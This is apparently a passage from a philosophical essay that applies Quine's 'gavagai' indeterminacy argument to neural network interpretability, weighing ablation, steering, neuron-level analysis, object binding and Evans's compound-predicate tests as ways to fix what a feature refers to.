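Noam Chomsky raised a different problem in "Quine's Empirical Assumptions" (1968). Every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence. Rival theories of electrons could in principle agree with every observation, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about electrons. Translation manuals also go beyond their evidence, and Chomsky saw no reason to treat them differently.

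Quine replied in the same issue of *Synthese* that the indeterminacy of translation is parallel to the underdetermination of physics, but additional to it. He held that even if we accepted current physics and somehow learned every truth about nature, including those nobody could observe, the choice between translation manuals would still be open. Even after we adopt theory A ourselves, we can translate the foreign physicist as believing its rival, B. One translation might be shorter and more direct, which would be a reason to choose it. But Quine thought that each might need moderately roundabout wording in different places, and our choice would then depend on which system we happened to find first.

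Chomsky later answered that the truths about nature include the truths of linguistics. If there is a fact about what a speaker means, it is one of the truths Quine asked us to suppose we know, and Quine can't exclude it without assuming his conclusion. Quine's physicalism requires facts about meaning to follow from physical facts that can be stated without mentioning meaning. Chomsky thought we could accept the claims of linguistics as true without linguistics having to meet this standard first.

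A neural network's weights are all in a file, and its activations for any input can be calculated from them. If the interpretations "cats" and "undetached cat parts" both fit everything in the file, no undiscovered structure inside the network can decide between them, whereas with a human speaker we might suspect that some undiscovered brain structure does. The file leaves out how people trained the network and what it is connected to, which might also matter to reference.

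### What recording, ablation and steering add

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence about a network's internals using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational evidence shows that two things go together. Interventional evidence shows that changing one changes the other. Counterfactual evidence shows whether, for a particular input, changing one would have changed the other. Evidence of one type does not support claims of the next type in this order.

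Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in one layer predict when it will refuse, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations produces refusals, the researcher may conclude that the change has this effect on the prompts tested. It doesn't follow that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would carry over to new kinds of prompt.

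Suppose a network answers questions about photographs, and one of its features is active for most photographs of cats. Most cats are furry, so it might be a fur-texture feature. Recording the feature's activity on other photographs helps test this. If it is active for a hairless sphynx cat and inactive for a fur coat, fur texture is a poor description of what activates it.

But recording does not show whether the network uses the feature, since a feature could track cats perfectly while no later layer uses it. To find out how the network uses a feature, a researcher has to change it. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, and lets the rest of the calculation run as normal. Steering sets the activation to a chosen value, often a high one, on inputs where it would otherwise be low. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits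 Updates*, found that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change what a model does.

Imagine that these experiments on the cat feature gave the following probabilities of the answer "yes":

| Photograph and question | Feature unchanged | Feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby: "Is there a cat?" | 0.95 | 0.20 (ablated) |
| Tabby: "Is anything furry?" | 0.97 | 0.95 (ablated) |
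| Leather sofa: "Is there a cat?" | 0.02 | 0.90 (steered) |
| Leather sofa: "Is the sofa furry?" | 0.03 | 0.04 (steered) |

If later layers used the feature as a sign of fur, ablating it should have affected the answer about fur on the tabby, and steering it should have made the network more likely to call the sofa furry. Neither happened, but the answers about cats changed a great deal. This is good evidence that the feature does not refer to fur texture, and would be even if the researcher had no photographs of sphynxes or fur coats.

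Now suppose the feature refers to undetached cat parts. Wherever there is an undetached cat part there is a cat, so a network that uses the feature as a sign of undetached cat parts should also answer "yes" to "Is there a cat?" when the feature is high. It should answer questions about fur just as before. The prediction for each row is the same as on the standard reading. The same is true for cat time-slices, because both are coincident rivals, which are present exactly when a cat is.

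More experiments of this kind would not help. In each one, the researcher gives the network a list of pixel values, sets the feature to some number, and records the probabilities the network outputs for words. A reading assigns a content to the feature, and perhaps to the output words, but changes none of these numbers. The same is true if the researcher changes a thousand features at once. People can therefore agree about the features and the outputs while disagreeing about what the features refer to.

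This argument isn't enough on its own, because results stated without any mention of content could still support a claim about content if some theory connects the two and predicts different results for different contents. A table of thermometer readings can support a theory about molecules without mentioning them. But the theories researchers use do not predict different results for cats and undetached cat parts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, for example, adopts a two-part test from Freiesleben. Part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the input contains instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. The feature in our example passes this test both for the concept of a cat and for the concept of an undetached cat part.

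Joshi and colleagues cite Quine's *Word and Object* and agree that neither automated descriptions nor interventions can pin down precisely what a feature means. They think counterfactual evidence is required. They compare a network's representations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The comparison fits the choice between cats and fur very well, since ablation and steering reveal a difference that recording might miss. But it does not fit the choice between cats and cat parts, because even if a researcher knew what the network would have answered for every photograph under every possible change, both readings would fit all the answers.

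Interventions can also mislead in more ordinary ways. An ablation may have no effect because other features compensate, and a very high steering value may push the network into a state that no real input would produce. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. Researchers can deal with these problems, unlike Quine's, by adding controls and testing more inputs.

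Quine answered a low-tech version of the same proposal. Readers suggested that the linguist could use screens, perhaps to hide part of a rabbit, to find out whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to parts of them. Quine replied that no such device could separate the stimulus meanings of the competing sentences, because they are identical. At most, a screen might help the linguist guess which translation of the language's pronouns, plurals and identity would work out most naturally. We could then say either that the other translations were never really open, or that they were open and we had found a practical reason to prefer one. Quine thought there was no substantive difference between the two. A critic who thinks that naturalness is evidence of what a speaker refers to will disagree.

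### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment on a feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024). The paper describes sparse autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. The largest autoencoder had 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any token (a word or piece of a word), and about 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

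One of the others responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and the weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. To check the label, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the text matched it for about 1,000 of the activations. Claude 3 Opus rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the label. The feature was also active for the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages, and for pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a feature becomes active when its supposed subject comes up.

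These results rule out several alternatives. A feature that tracked the English phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" would not respond to pictures or to Russian text. One that tracked San Francisco in general should respond as strongly to Alcatraz as to the bridge.

The researchers then held the feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, and Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They took this as support for the label because they had chosen the label only from texts that activate the feature, then intervened in conversations where it would normally be inactive. The result is still strange, since someone who can't stop thinking about the bridge doesn't usually claim to be it. The experiment therefore shows that the feature's effects concern the bridge, but not that the model was using the feature in its normal way.

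Another of their experiments is more informative because it changed a feature in both directions. The feature was active for many kinds of error in computer code. When they raised it on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they pushed it strongly negative on code with a bug, the model predicted what the code would have output without the bug.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reproduced the basic extraction and steering results on Meta's open model Llama 3.1, but found that steering was fragile, with effects that depended on the layer, the strength and the context. A researcher who tries to confirm a label by steering at many strengths and reports the one that works therefore has a weaker test than it appears.

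Even if steering worked perfectly, it would not show whether a feature refers to the Golden Gate Bridge or to a rival such as the bridge's current time-slice or the property of being that bridge. A feature for any of these would make the model more likely to print the bridge's name. When the model claims to be the Golden Gate Bridge, we naturally take its words to refer to the bridge, but the output helps us only because we already know how to interpret English sentences.

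### A neuron that adds "John"

Most early labels described what activates a feature. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined what single neurons contribute to a language model's output. As a language model processes each token, it keeps a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, which researchers call the residual stream. If a neuron's activation is *a*, it adds

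*a* × *w*

to the residual stream, where *w* is a list of numbers that training has fixed for that neuron. The activation changes with the context, but *w* does not. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". On this description, every neuron carries out a small steering experiment whenever it becomes active.

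To interpret *w*, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each earlier number in a calculation would change each later number. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). The result shows roughly which words become more likely when *w* is added to the residual stream.

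Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

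One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". The neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the product is negative whenever the gate is open. The neuron therefore adds a negative multiple of *w*, and this promotes "John".

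The output of neuron L28 n2760 has the same function in computer security texts and in scripture, but a researcher who looked only at the inputs might conclude that the neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of the two. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explicitly put what a neuron computes first. They trace what drives it and what uses its output, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question.

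Their tests on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B support the approach. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

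### Causes or effects?

L28 n2760 raises the question of whether to read a unit's content from what activates it or from what it does. Smoke sets off a smoke alarm, for example, and the noise makes people leave the building. We could take the alarm to represent smoke, to give an instruction to leave, or both.

The choice resembles Quine's in one respect. Two researchers could agree about every activation, weight and intervention result, and still disagree about whether the neuron's content is the set of contexts that activate it or the name "John". No further measurement would settle this, because they disagree about which measurements matter to content.

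But the two descriptions don't compete in the way that "cats" and "undetached cat parts" do. Prompts about password crackers are easy to tell apart from the word "John", and experiments can check each description separately. Both can be true, since one describes the neuron's inputs and the other its output. They conflict only if a neuron must have exactly one content. A theory of representation might give a good reason to choose the input or the output, or might assign two contents, as many people would for the smoke alarm. Quine's stimulus meaning also involved both inputs and outputs, since he defined it by the stimulations that would cause a speaker to assent or dissent.

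Quine's problem returns whether we take a feature's content to be fixed by its causes or by its effects. If the causes of the cat feature fix its content, we have to decide whether those causes are cats, cat parts or time-slices of cats, since all three are present in the same photographs. If its effects fix its content, the relevant effect is that it makes the word "cat" more likely, and we have to decide what "cat" refers to. An output word may settle little even when the candidate referents are not present together, as a cat and its parts are. The neuron that adds "John" produces the same four letters for a computer program and for an evangelist, and the rest of the sentence determines which one the model is writing about. If effects fix content, it is probably better to call this a neuron for the name than a neuron for anyone who bears it.

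### What a mechanism can show

A defender of the hopeful view might reply that all this treats the network's internals as more behaviour, when they are the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Two systems that give the same answers to every question may still compute them differently, and the mechanism shows how each one does it.

A language model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may answer "Austin" because it has memorised the connection between the two cities, or because it first works out that Dallas is in Texas. The answer alone is consistent with both. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that carry the step from a city to its state, and steered them to change the model's answer. If replacing one state with another changes the capital accordingly, that is strong evidence for the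 intermediate step. Quine's linguist could only have guessed at this step from the pattern of a speaker's answers, and it is reasonable to think the step bears on what the model represents.

So there are facts about computation that behaviour leaves open and a mechanism reveals. Whether a mechanism also fixes reference is less clear, because even a fully known mechanism can support more than one account of what it computes. Take an electronic component with two inputs and one output:

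| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

Suppose an electronic component outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If a high voltage means "true", the component computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. If a low voltage means "true", the same component computes "or", because its output is true when at least one input is. An engineer who knows the position of every electron in the component can't tell which reading is correct. Connecting the inputs to seat-belt sensors helps, because we can then see that a high voltage goes with a fastened belt, but this information comes from the connections rather than the component itself.

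The cat feature has connections of this kind, with photographs at one end and English at the other. Like any causal constraint on reference, these connections can rule out cherries as what the feature refers to, but not rivals that coincide with cats, because those fit the connections at both ends.

The mechanism between a network's input and output does not show whether the network refers to whole cats or to cat parts, because how a system recognises something is different from what it recognises. One doctor may diagnose measles from a rash and another from a blood test, and both have diagnosed measles. Similarly, two networks could give the same answers about every photograph, one by detecting ears, whiskers and a tail and adding up the evidence, and the other by comparing the outline of the whole animal with a stored pattern. This difference does not imply that the first refers to cat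 parts and the second to cats. A detector for *undetached* cat parts would have to ignore shed fur and respond only to parts that belong to a cat, so it would need the same evidence as a detector for cats and could use the same weights.

A mechanism that does more than detect cats would be harder to reinterpret. Suppose a network creates an internal record when a cat enters a video, adds "black" and "asleep" to it, keeps it while the cat is behind a sofa, and uses it again when the cat comes out. A second cat gets its own record, and changing one record changes the network's output about that cat but not the other. Researchers studying how networks bind properties to objects look for structures of this kind. These would still be facts about vehicles of representation, but they would show that the network treats a succession of tails, ears and moments as one thing. Quine thought a linguist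 could establish this about a speaker only by first deciding how to translate "the same".

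## Can counting, identity and compound concepts rule out the rivals?

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans argued that a linguist can learn what "rabbit" refers to from plain descriptions such as "white rabbit", before asking how many rabbits there are or whether this is the same rabbit as before. He relied only on speakers' assent and dissent, which Quine accepted as evidence, so Quine could not object that the argument brought in facts about the mind.

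### White rabbits and white legs

A speaker will accept "White here and rabbit here" if there is a rabbit and something white nearby, such as a sheet of paper. "White rabbit" requires more than this. Quine thought the white and the rabbit must overlap, so that a good-sized portion of the rabbit is itself white. Evans imagined several brown rabbits with white tails, huddled so that the tails form one continuous white patch. The patch consists entirely of rabbit, but speakers would still deny that there is a white rabbit.

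The white has to spread over a single rabbit, so a speaker who uses the description correctly must be sensitive to where one rabbit stops and another starts. Evans took this as the reason to say that the word refers to whole rabbits. He thought words for number and identity come later, and that we interpret them in light of what the nouns refer to.

To test a rival, Evans asked how it would explain the use of a compound in terms of its parts. An object satisfies a predicate if the predicate is true of it. Calvo Garzon writes the standard theory with two clauses:

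- *x* satisfies "gavagai" if and only if *x* is a rabbit.
- *x* satisfies "white *F*" if and only if *x* is white and *x* satisfies *F*.

It follows that "white gavagai" is true of white rabbits and nothing else. The rival theory keeps the clause for "white" and changes the other:

- *x* satisfies "gavagai" if and only if *x* is an undetached rabbit part.

If "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", then "white gavagai" is true of any white undetached rabbit part. A brown rabbit with one white leg has such a part, so speakers who see one should assent to "White gavagai?", but they do not.

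The obvious repair is to change the clause for "white" as well. If "white" applies to parts of white rabbits, the brown rabbit with a white leg no longer counts as white, but the word is then false of white paper and white houses. If it applies to parts of any white thing, it is true of both, but the claw on the white leg is part of a white thing, so the brown rabbit counts as white again. Hookway avoided both problems by giving "white" one meaning next to "gavagai" and another elsewhere, much as he had with "two".

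Evans also considered a rabbit that is partly red and partly green. If the rival theory takes "partly red gavagai" to mean "red rabbit part", it can handle a rabbit with a red patch, since the patch is a red rabbit part. But speakers will also accept "partly red, partly green gavagai" for some rabbits, and on the rival theory this requires a single part that is both red all over and green all over, which is impossible.

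This case rules out only a rival that gives "partly red" its new meaning, because a large enough part of the rabbit is itself partly red and partly green in the ordinary sense.

### Ninety-nine per cent of a rabbit

Calvo Garzon built a rival on large parts. Earlier versions had treated all undetached parts alike, from a claw to nearly the whole animal. He proposed that "gavagai" applies only to parts that make up 99% of a rabbit, including 99% of its surface. In simplified form, his clauses are:

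- *x* satisfies "gavagai" if and only if *x* is a 99% undetached rabbit part.
- *x* satisfies "white *F*" if and only if *x* is white and *x* satisfies *F*.
- *x* satisfies "partly *G* *F*" if and only if some undetached part of *x* is *G* and *x* satisfies *F*.

"White" and "partly" have their ordinary meanings here, and the theory is as short as the standard one. It is still a real rival, because any 99% part of a rabbit lacks the remaining 1%.

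Suppose the white leg covers 10% of the brown rabbit's surface. Even a 99% part that leaves out only brown fur is about 10% white (10/99), so no 99% part of this rabbit is white. Smaller parts would not work, because if "gavagai" applied to 5% parts, a brown rabbit with a white patch over 5% of its surface would count as a white gavagai. The red and green rabbit also fits the 99% reading, since it has 99% parts that include both colours.

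The match with the standard theory is not exact. Suppose people call a thing white if at least 99% of its surface is white, and a rabbit's surface is 98.5% white. The rabbit doesn't count as white, but a 99% part that leaves out only dark fur does, because 98.5/99, or about 99.5%, of its surface is white. Ordinary speakers have no precise threshold, so their answers would hardly reveal the difference. Researchers could measure the difference in a network, but a defender of the rival theory could move the threshold slightly to make up for it.

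Counting is harder, because a single rabbit has indefinitely many 99% parts. We get a different one each time we leave out a different 1%. If "two" keeps its ordinary meaning, "two gavagai" is false even when there are two rabbits, since there are far more than two 99% parts. Calvo Garzon therefore reads "two" as "two non-overlapping". "There are exactly two gavagai" then means:

There are 99% rabbit parts *x* and *y* that share no matter, and every 99% rabbit part overlaps *x* or *y*.

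This gives the right count. Two 99% parts of the same rabbit share at least 98% of it, so *x* and *y* must come from different rabbits, and a third rabbit would supply a part that overlaps neither. The same rule works for roses and stones, so this theory does not need Hookway's list of kinds.

"The same one" has to change too. If someone points twice at a rabbit, they may have pointed at two different 99% parts, but the parts overlap, so "the same" can mean "overlapping". This fails over longer periods. A newborn rabbit grows to many times its weight and replaces much of its original matter, so a 99% part of the adult may share no matter with a 99% part of the newborn, although speakers will say it is the same gavagai. "The same" would have to mean "part of the same animal", which is the adjustment Quine first suggested. Conjoined twins are a problem even at a single moment. If they share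 a tenth of their bodies, every 99% part of one overlaps every 99% part of the other, so someone using the overlap rule would count one animal where most people would count two.

A sentence with "every" causes trouble in a much more ordinary situation, such as when a rabbit has one small green spot covering less than 1% of its surface. "Every gavagai here is partly green" is true if gavagais are rabbits, but false if they are 99% parts of rabbits, because some of those parts leave out the spot.

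| Scene and question | Rabbits | Any undetached part | 99% parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown rabbit, one white leg: "White gavagai?" | no | yes | no |
| Red and green rabbit: "Partly red, partly green gavagai?" | yes | no | yes |
| Two rabbits: "Two gavagai?" | yes | no | yes, if "two" means "two non-overlapping" |
| Rabbit with a tiny green spot: "Is every gavagai partly green?" | yes | no | no |

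A defender can also reinterpret "every" so that the last question means "Does every rabbit have at least one 99% part that is partly green?", and the answer is yes. Wilcock (2001), in *The Naturalization of Intentionality*, argues that, in general, reinterpreting the quantifiers (words such as "some" and "every") can preserve the truth value of each complete sentence on the rival reading.

A neater solution is to let "gavagai" refer to all of a living rabbit except its heart. Each rabbit has exactly one such part, with the same outer surface as the rabbit, so sentences about colour, sentences that count rabbits and sentences with "every" keep their truth values without any change to other words. The part also lasts as long as the rabbit does, so "the same one" can keep its meaning. Only words for things like weight and internal organs would need adjusting. This is a proxy function, like the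 one that replaces a cat with its head, but it works better because it keeps the animal's whole surface.

None of Evans's cases rules out that "rabbit" refers to a rabbit without its heart, but the principle behind them might. Williams reads Evans as holding that a word should refer to things whose boundaries in space and time its users are sensitive to. Speakers respond to where a rabbit's fur ends, and nothing they say about white rabbits depends on where a rabbit's heart begins. But they would respond the same way if "rabbit" referred to a rabbit without its heart, so the principle can't come from the pattern of their responses. Williams suggests that Evans based it on a preference for simple theories.

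### Rabbits one moment at a time

A time-slice of a rabbit has the same colour and outline as the whole animal at that moment, so "white rabbit" does not rule out time-slices. Evans objected that they cannot handle tense. If "a rabbit was running" requires a past rabbit stage that ran, he thought, the sentence might be true of an animal that no longer exists. If instead every stage of a rabbit counts as running when any one of them does, a rabbit that ran yesterday counts as running now.

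Williams answers this with a full theory for a fragment of English, which includes a relation between stages. Two stages are temporal counterparts if, intuitively, they belong to the same rabbit. A present stage was running yesterday if it has a counterpart from yesterday that was running. So the stage on the lawn can be still now and have run yesterday, even though the stage that ran is a different one.

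The counterpart relation also gives the right counts. A rabbit that spends Tuesday in a hutch has infinitely many stages there, but they are all counterparts of one another, so a speaker who counts by counterparts counts one rabbit. Suppose instead that Flopsy occupies the hutch in the morning and dies, and a new rabbit, Mopsy, occupies it in the afternoon. No morning stage is a counterpart of any afternoon stage, so the count for Tuesday is two.

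Critics may object that the counterpart relation is just identity under another name. Williams replies that everyone needs an account of what makes successive stages belong to the same thing, even if they don't think "rabbit" refers to stages. He concludes that the stage theory predicts the same assent and dissent as the standard one in all but very unusual contexts. This makes stages harder to rule out than parts.

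### Fodor's ear

Jerry Fodor applied the idea of compound concepts to thought. He favoured a kind of theory on which thinking uses symbols in the brain, and a symbol gets its content from the things it carries information about. Anything that carries information about rabbits also carries information about undetached rabbit parts, so the theory seems unable to distinguish them. Gates argues in *The price of information* (1996) that no theory of this sort can distinguish them, and that attempts to fix the problem take supporters of these theories further from their goal of explaining content in purely natural terms. Fodor offered a solution in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994).

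He added facts about how a thinker draws inferences. For instance, we can recognise a thinker's symbol for "and" because the thinker moves from two thoughts to their combination and back. We then look for a pair of concepts, one for a whole and one for a part of it, such as RABBIT and EAR. On the standard reading, nothing is both a rabbit and an ear, so a thinker will reject "That is a rabbit and an ear". But if RABBIT applies to undetached rabbit parts, it applies to any ear still attached to a rabbit, and the thinker should accept the sentence when it is about such an ear. Since thinkers reject it, the parts reading must be wrong.

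Ray (1997), in *Fodor and the Inscrutability Problem*, uses three counterexamples to argue that the strategy cannot succeed. One weakness is that it assumes the rival reading treats both concepts in the same way. If RABBIT applies to parts that last for years and EAR to momentary stages of ears, nothing satisfies both, so the thinker is right to reject the combination. The 99% reading works even if both concepts are treated in the same way, because an ear is far less than 99% of a rabbit and so nothing satisfies both RABBIT and EAR.

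Fodor's example is a bigger problem for the interpretation that uses small parts. Williams constructed a theory on which "rabbit" applies to every tiny particle of a rabbit. He could deal with the white leg by saying that "white" is true of a particle if it and its fellow parts together have a white outer surface. The fellow parts are those of the whole rabbit when the conversation is about rabbits, and those of the ear when it is about ears. But a speaker can change the subject mid-sentence. Suppose someone tugs a black rabbit's white ear and says "This is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit". On Williams's theory the sentence is literally true, but most of us would take it for a pun.

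Williams judged this a serious problem for particles and found no equivalent problem for stages. The closest sentence about stages would be "There is something that is both a statue and a lump of clay", which many people accept.

### Which patches belong together?

Fodor's test depends on a thinker being able to say of one thing that it is both *F* and *G*. Two features being active together in a network isn't enough for this, as the example of the black cat on the white sofa showed. Before applying Fodor's test or Evans's, a researcher has to find out whether the network connects features that apply to the same thing.

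Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for such a connection in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Without changing the transformer, the researchers trained a probe, a small extra calculation that takes the lists for two patches and predicts whether the patches belong to the same object. The probe was more than 90% accurate.

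It did well on networks that had learned from labelled photographs, from captions, or from comparing altered versions of one image, but much worse on a network that had learned to fill in missing patches. This suggests that the ability comes from training, not just from the transformer design. Removing the information from the activations made the networks worse at other tasks, which is evidence that they use it.

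If a network groups a patch on a cat's ear with a patch on its tail, we can't say that it treats each visible part of the cat as a separate item. This counts against the crudest version of the view that the cat feature refers to cat parts. But a defender of that view can interpret the grouping as "parts of the same animal" and still say that the cat feature refers to the parts.

A probe for "same object" learns from examples in which people have already decided what counts as one object. Another probe, trained on outlines of ears, legs and tails, might also do well. A network could carry information about both whole objects and their parts, so a high score for either probe would not show which division matters for the cat feature. Finding out would require removing each kind of information separately and checking whether the network's answers about cats change.

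Earlier work on language models shows more clearly how the connection might work. A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that models attach matching patterns, which they called binding IDs, to the things and properties that go together. "Green" and "square" share one binding ID, and "blue" and "circle" share another. By changing the binding IDs in the activations, the researchers could make a model mix up which property belonged to which thing. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they examined from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

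This bears on whether features work like terms at all. If a model had only a list of active features, we could read them as "it is squaring", "it is circling", "it is greening" and "it is bluing", with no objects involved. That reading leaves out the information the tags add. A defender could add this information with phrases like "it is squaring greenly", but would need one for every combination the model can represent.

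Tags also allow a version of Evans's red and green rabbit. Suppose a model reads about a cat that is partly black and partly white, and attaches both descriptions to the cat's tag. The tag cannot stand for a cat part that fits both descriptions by being black all over and white all over, because no such part exists. It could stand for the whole animal, with the cat feature meaning that the animal is made up of undetached cat parts. As with the number "2" in the counting network, the rival works only if another piece of the network refers to the whole cat.

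### Units that respond to number

Counting experiments can exclude other rivals. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, studied a network trained to classify photographs but not to count. They showed it dot patterns and found that nearly a tenth of the units they examined responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. To check that these units were not responding to something simpler, they varied the size and shape of the dots, and in one set of images kept their total area constant.

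If the units measured the total area of the dots, they should have responded equally to three large dots and twelve small ones with the same total area. Instead, they respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. This counts against a reading on which the dots are portions of a single scattered stuff, like Quine's fusion of all rabbits. It also counts against a simple count of dot parts, because large dots have more parts of any given size than small ones. A defender of the dot-parts reading can still interpret a unit that responds most to three as meaning "three separate wholes composed of", and interpret other units as referring to the dot parts.

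The discovery is weaker evidence that the network has a concept of number. *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim et al., 2021) reports units with similar preferences in networks whose weights were still random. A researcher may be able to tell threes from fours by recording such a unit even if the network never uses it to count. A better test of the counting network would be to change the units for "three" and see whether its answer changes to match, first for cats and then for dogs and roses. A unit that passed this test for all of them would be much more like a numeral than one that just responds most to images with three blobs.

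### Still images and video

A network trained only on still photographs never has to track a cat from one moment to the next. Its training images may include the same cat twice, but unless something connects the two pictures, training gives it no basis for treating them differently from pictures of two similar cats. Its later layers can group an ear with a tail and count the cats in a picture, but nothing the network does depends on when a cat begins or ends.

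For this network, even Evans's principle about boundaries gives no reason to prefer cats to time-slices. The network is sensitive to a cat's boundaries in space but not in time, so one could argue that it represents momentary cats. The people who labelled the photographs had lasting animals in mind, but we would need a further argument to show that this settles what the network's feature refers to.

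Networks that learn from video have more evidence to use. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used a method from infant research to compare a network's prediction errors for possible events with its errors for impossible ones, such as an object disappearing while out of sight. A network trained to predict its own internal representations of hidden regions of videos made larger errors on the impossible events. Even versions trained on only a week of video did better than chance. Networks that predicted individual pixels, and language models that could also process video, performed closer to chance.

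These errors are hard to explain if the network treats every frame as a new collection of unrelated things. It seems to predict that an object that goes behind a screen will come out again. But this prediction is also easy to describe in terms of time-slices. Williams's counterpart relation connects the slice that goes behind the screen with the slice that comes out, and the network makes a large error when the later counterpart is missing.

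The neuroscientist Eric Thomson suggested a more direct test in the comments on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* Psychologists have proposed that human vision uses markers that stick to individual objects and follow them as they move. If we could record these markers, we could count how many the visual system assigns to a rabbit. Thomson imagined films in which rabbit parts come together and pull apart. Finding two markers while the parts are separate and one after they join would be evidence that the system treats the joined parts as one thing. He also cited simultanagnosia, a disorder in which people can see only one object at a time, as evidence of what the visual system counts as an object.

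A researcher could run such films through a video network and look for the kind of internal record imagined earlier, which follows one cat and affects only the answers about that cat. Finding one would be good evidence that the network tracks whole animals. In the same discussion, Josh Weisberg doubted that the visual system could separate rabbits from collections of undetached rabbit parts or from stages, because those distinctions seem too fine for vision to provide. Indeed, the record could follow the animal while the cat feature describes its parts, or the record could be a chain of counterparts. Both descriptions fit the films, but anyone giving either description has to mention the whole cat, or the relation that unites its stages, to say which parts or stages go together.

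## Does a simpler account of the network's concepts favour cats?

The standard reading is simpler than the undetached-parts reading because we have to mention cats to say what an undetached cat part is, but we can say what a cat is without mentioning undetached parts. It also needs fewer rules than many of its rivals. Quine could accept this and treat it as a matter of convenience. Gareth Evans and the British philosopher of language Crispin Wright argued in different ways that simplicity can be evidence of what a speaker's words refer to.

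### One state for each word

In a 1981 paper, Evans treated a theory of meaning as a description of something speakers know but cannot state. Calvo Garzon sets out Evans's example, a language whose ten names and ten predicates combine to form 100 sentences. One sentence, "Fa", is true if and only if Pete is sad.

Two theories give the right truth conditions for every sentence. One has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The other has 21: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for combining a name with a predicate. The sentences a speaker accepts or rejects could not favour either theory.

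But suppose a stroke leaves a speaker unable to understand "Fa". If the list describes how the speaker understands the language, the other 99 sentences may be unaffected. If a single state underlies the speaker's understanding of "a" in every sentence, and the stroke destroyed that state, the speaker will also stop understanding the other nine sentences about Pete. The order in which people learn sentences could provide similar evidence. Evans concluded that the way a theory derives the meaning of a sentence should match a causal structure in the speaker. Philosophers call this requirement the mirror constraint. Wright (1986), in *How can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, says this structure is presumably neurophysiological.

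Christopher Hookway replied that a follower of Quine could ignore psychological explanations unless they referred to physical mechanisms. Evans had already said that the decisive test would be a causal explanation of how people understand sentences, probably in terms of the brain. Researchers can look for such an explanation in a neural network. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies an account that Martin Davies developed from Evans's work to a toy network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network could answer correctly for the Eiffel Tower and the Sacré-Coeur using a separate process for each prompt, but it would then fail Davies's requirement of causal systematicity, which is that answers following the same pattern must have a common internal cause.

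A test of this kind could count against Hookway's rival theory, which gives "white" one rule next to "gavagai" and another everywhere else. Suppose that ablating one feature stops a network from reporting white cats, white paper and white houses. The network then uses one state in all these contexts, and the theory's two rules describe a division that the network doesn't have. If the ablation affected reports of white paper and white houses but not of white cats, the theory would gain support.

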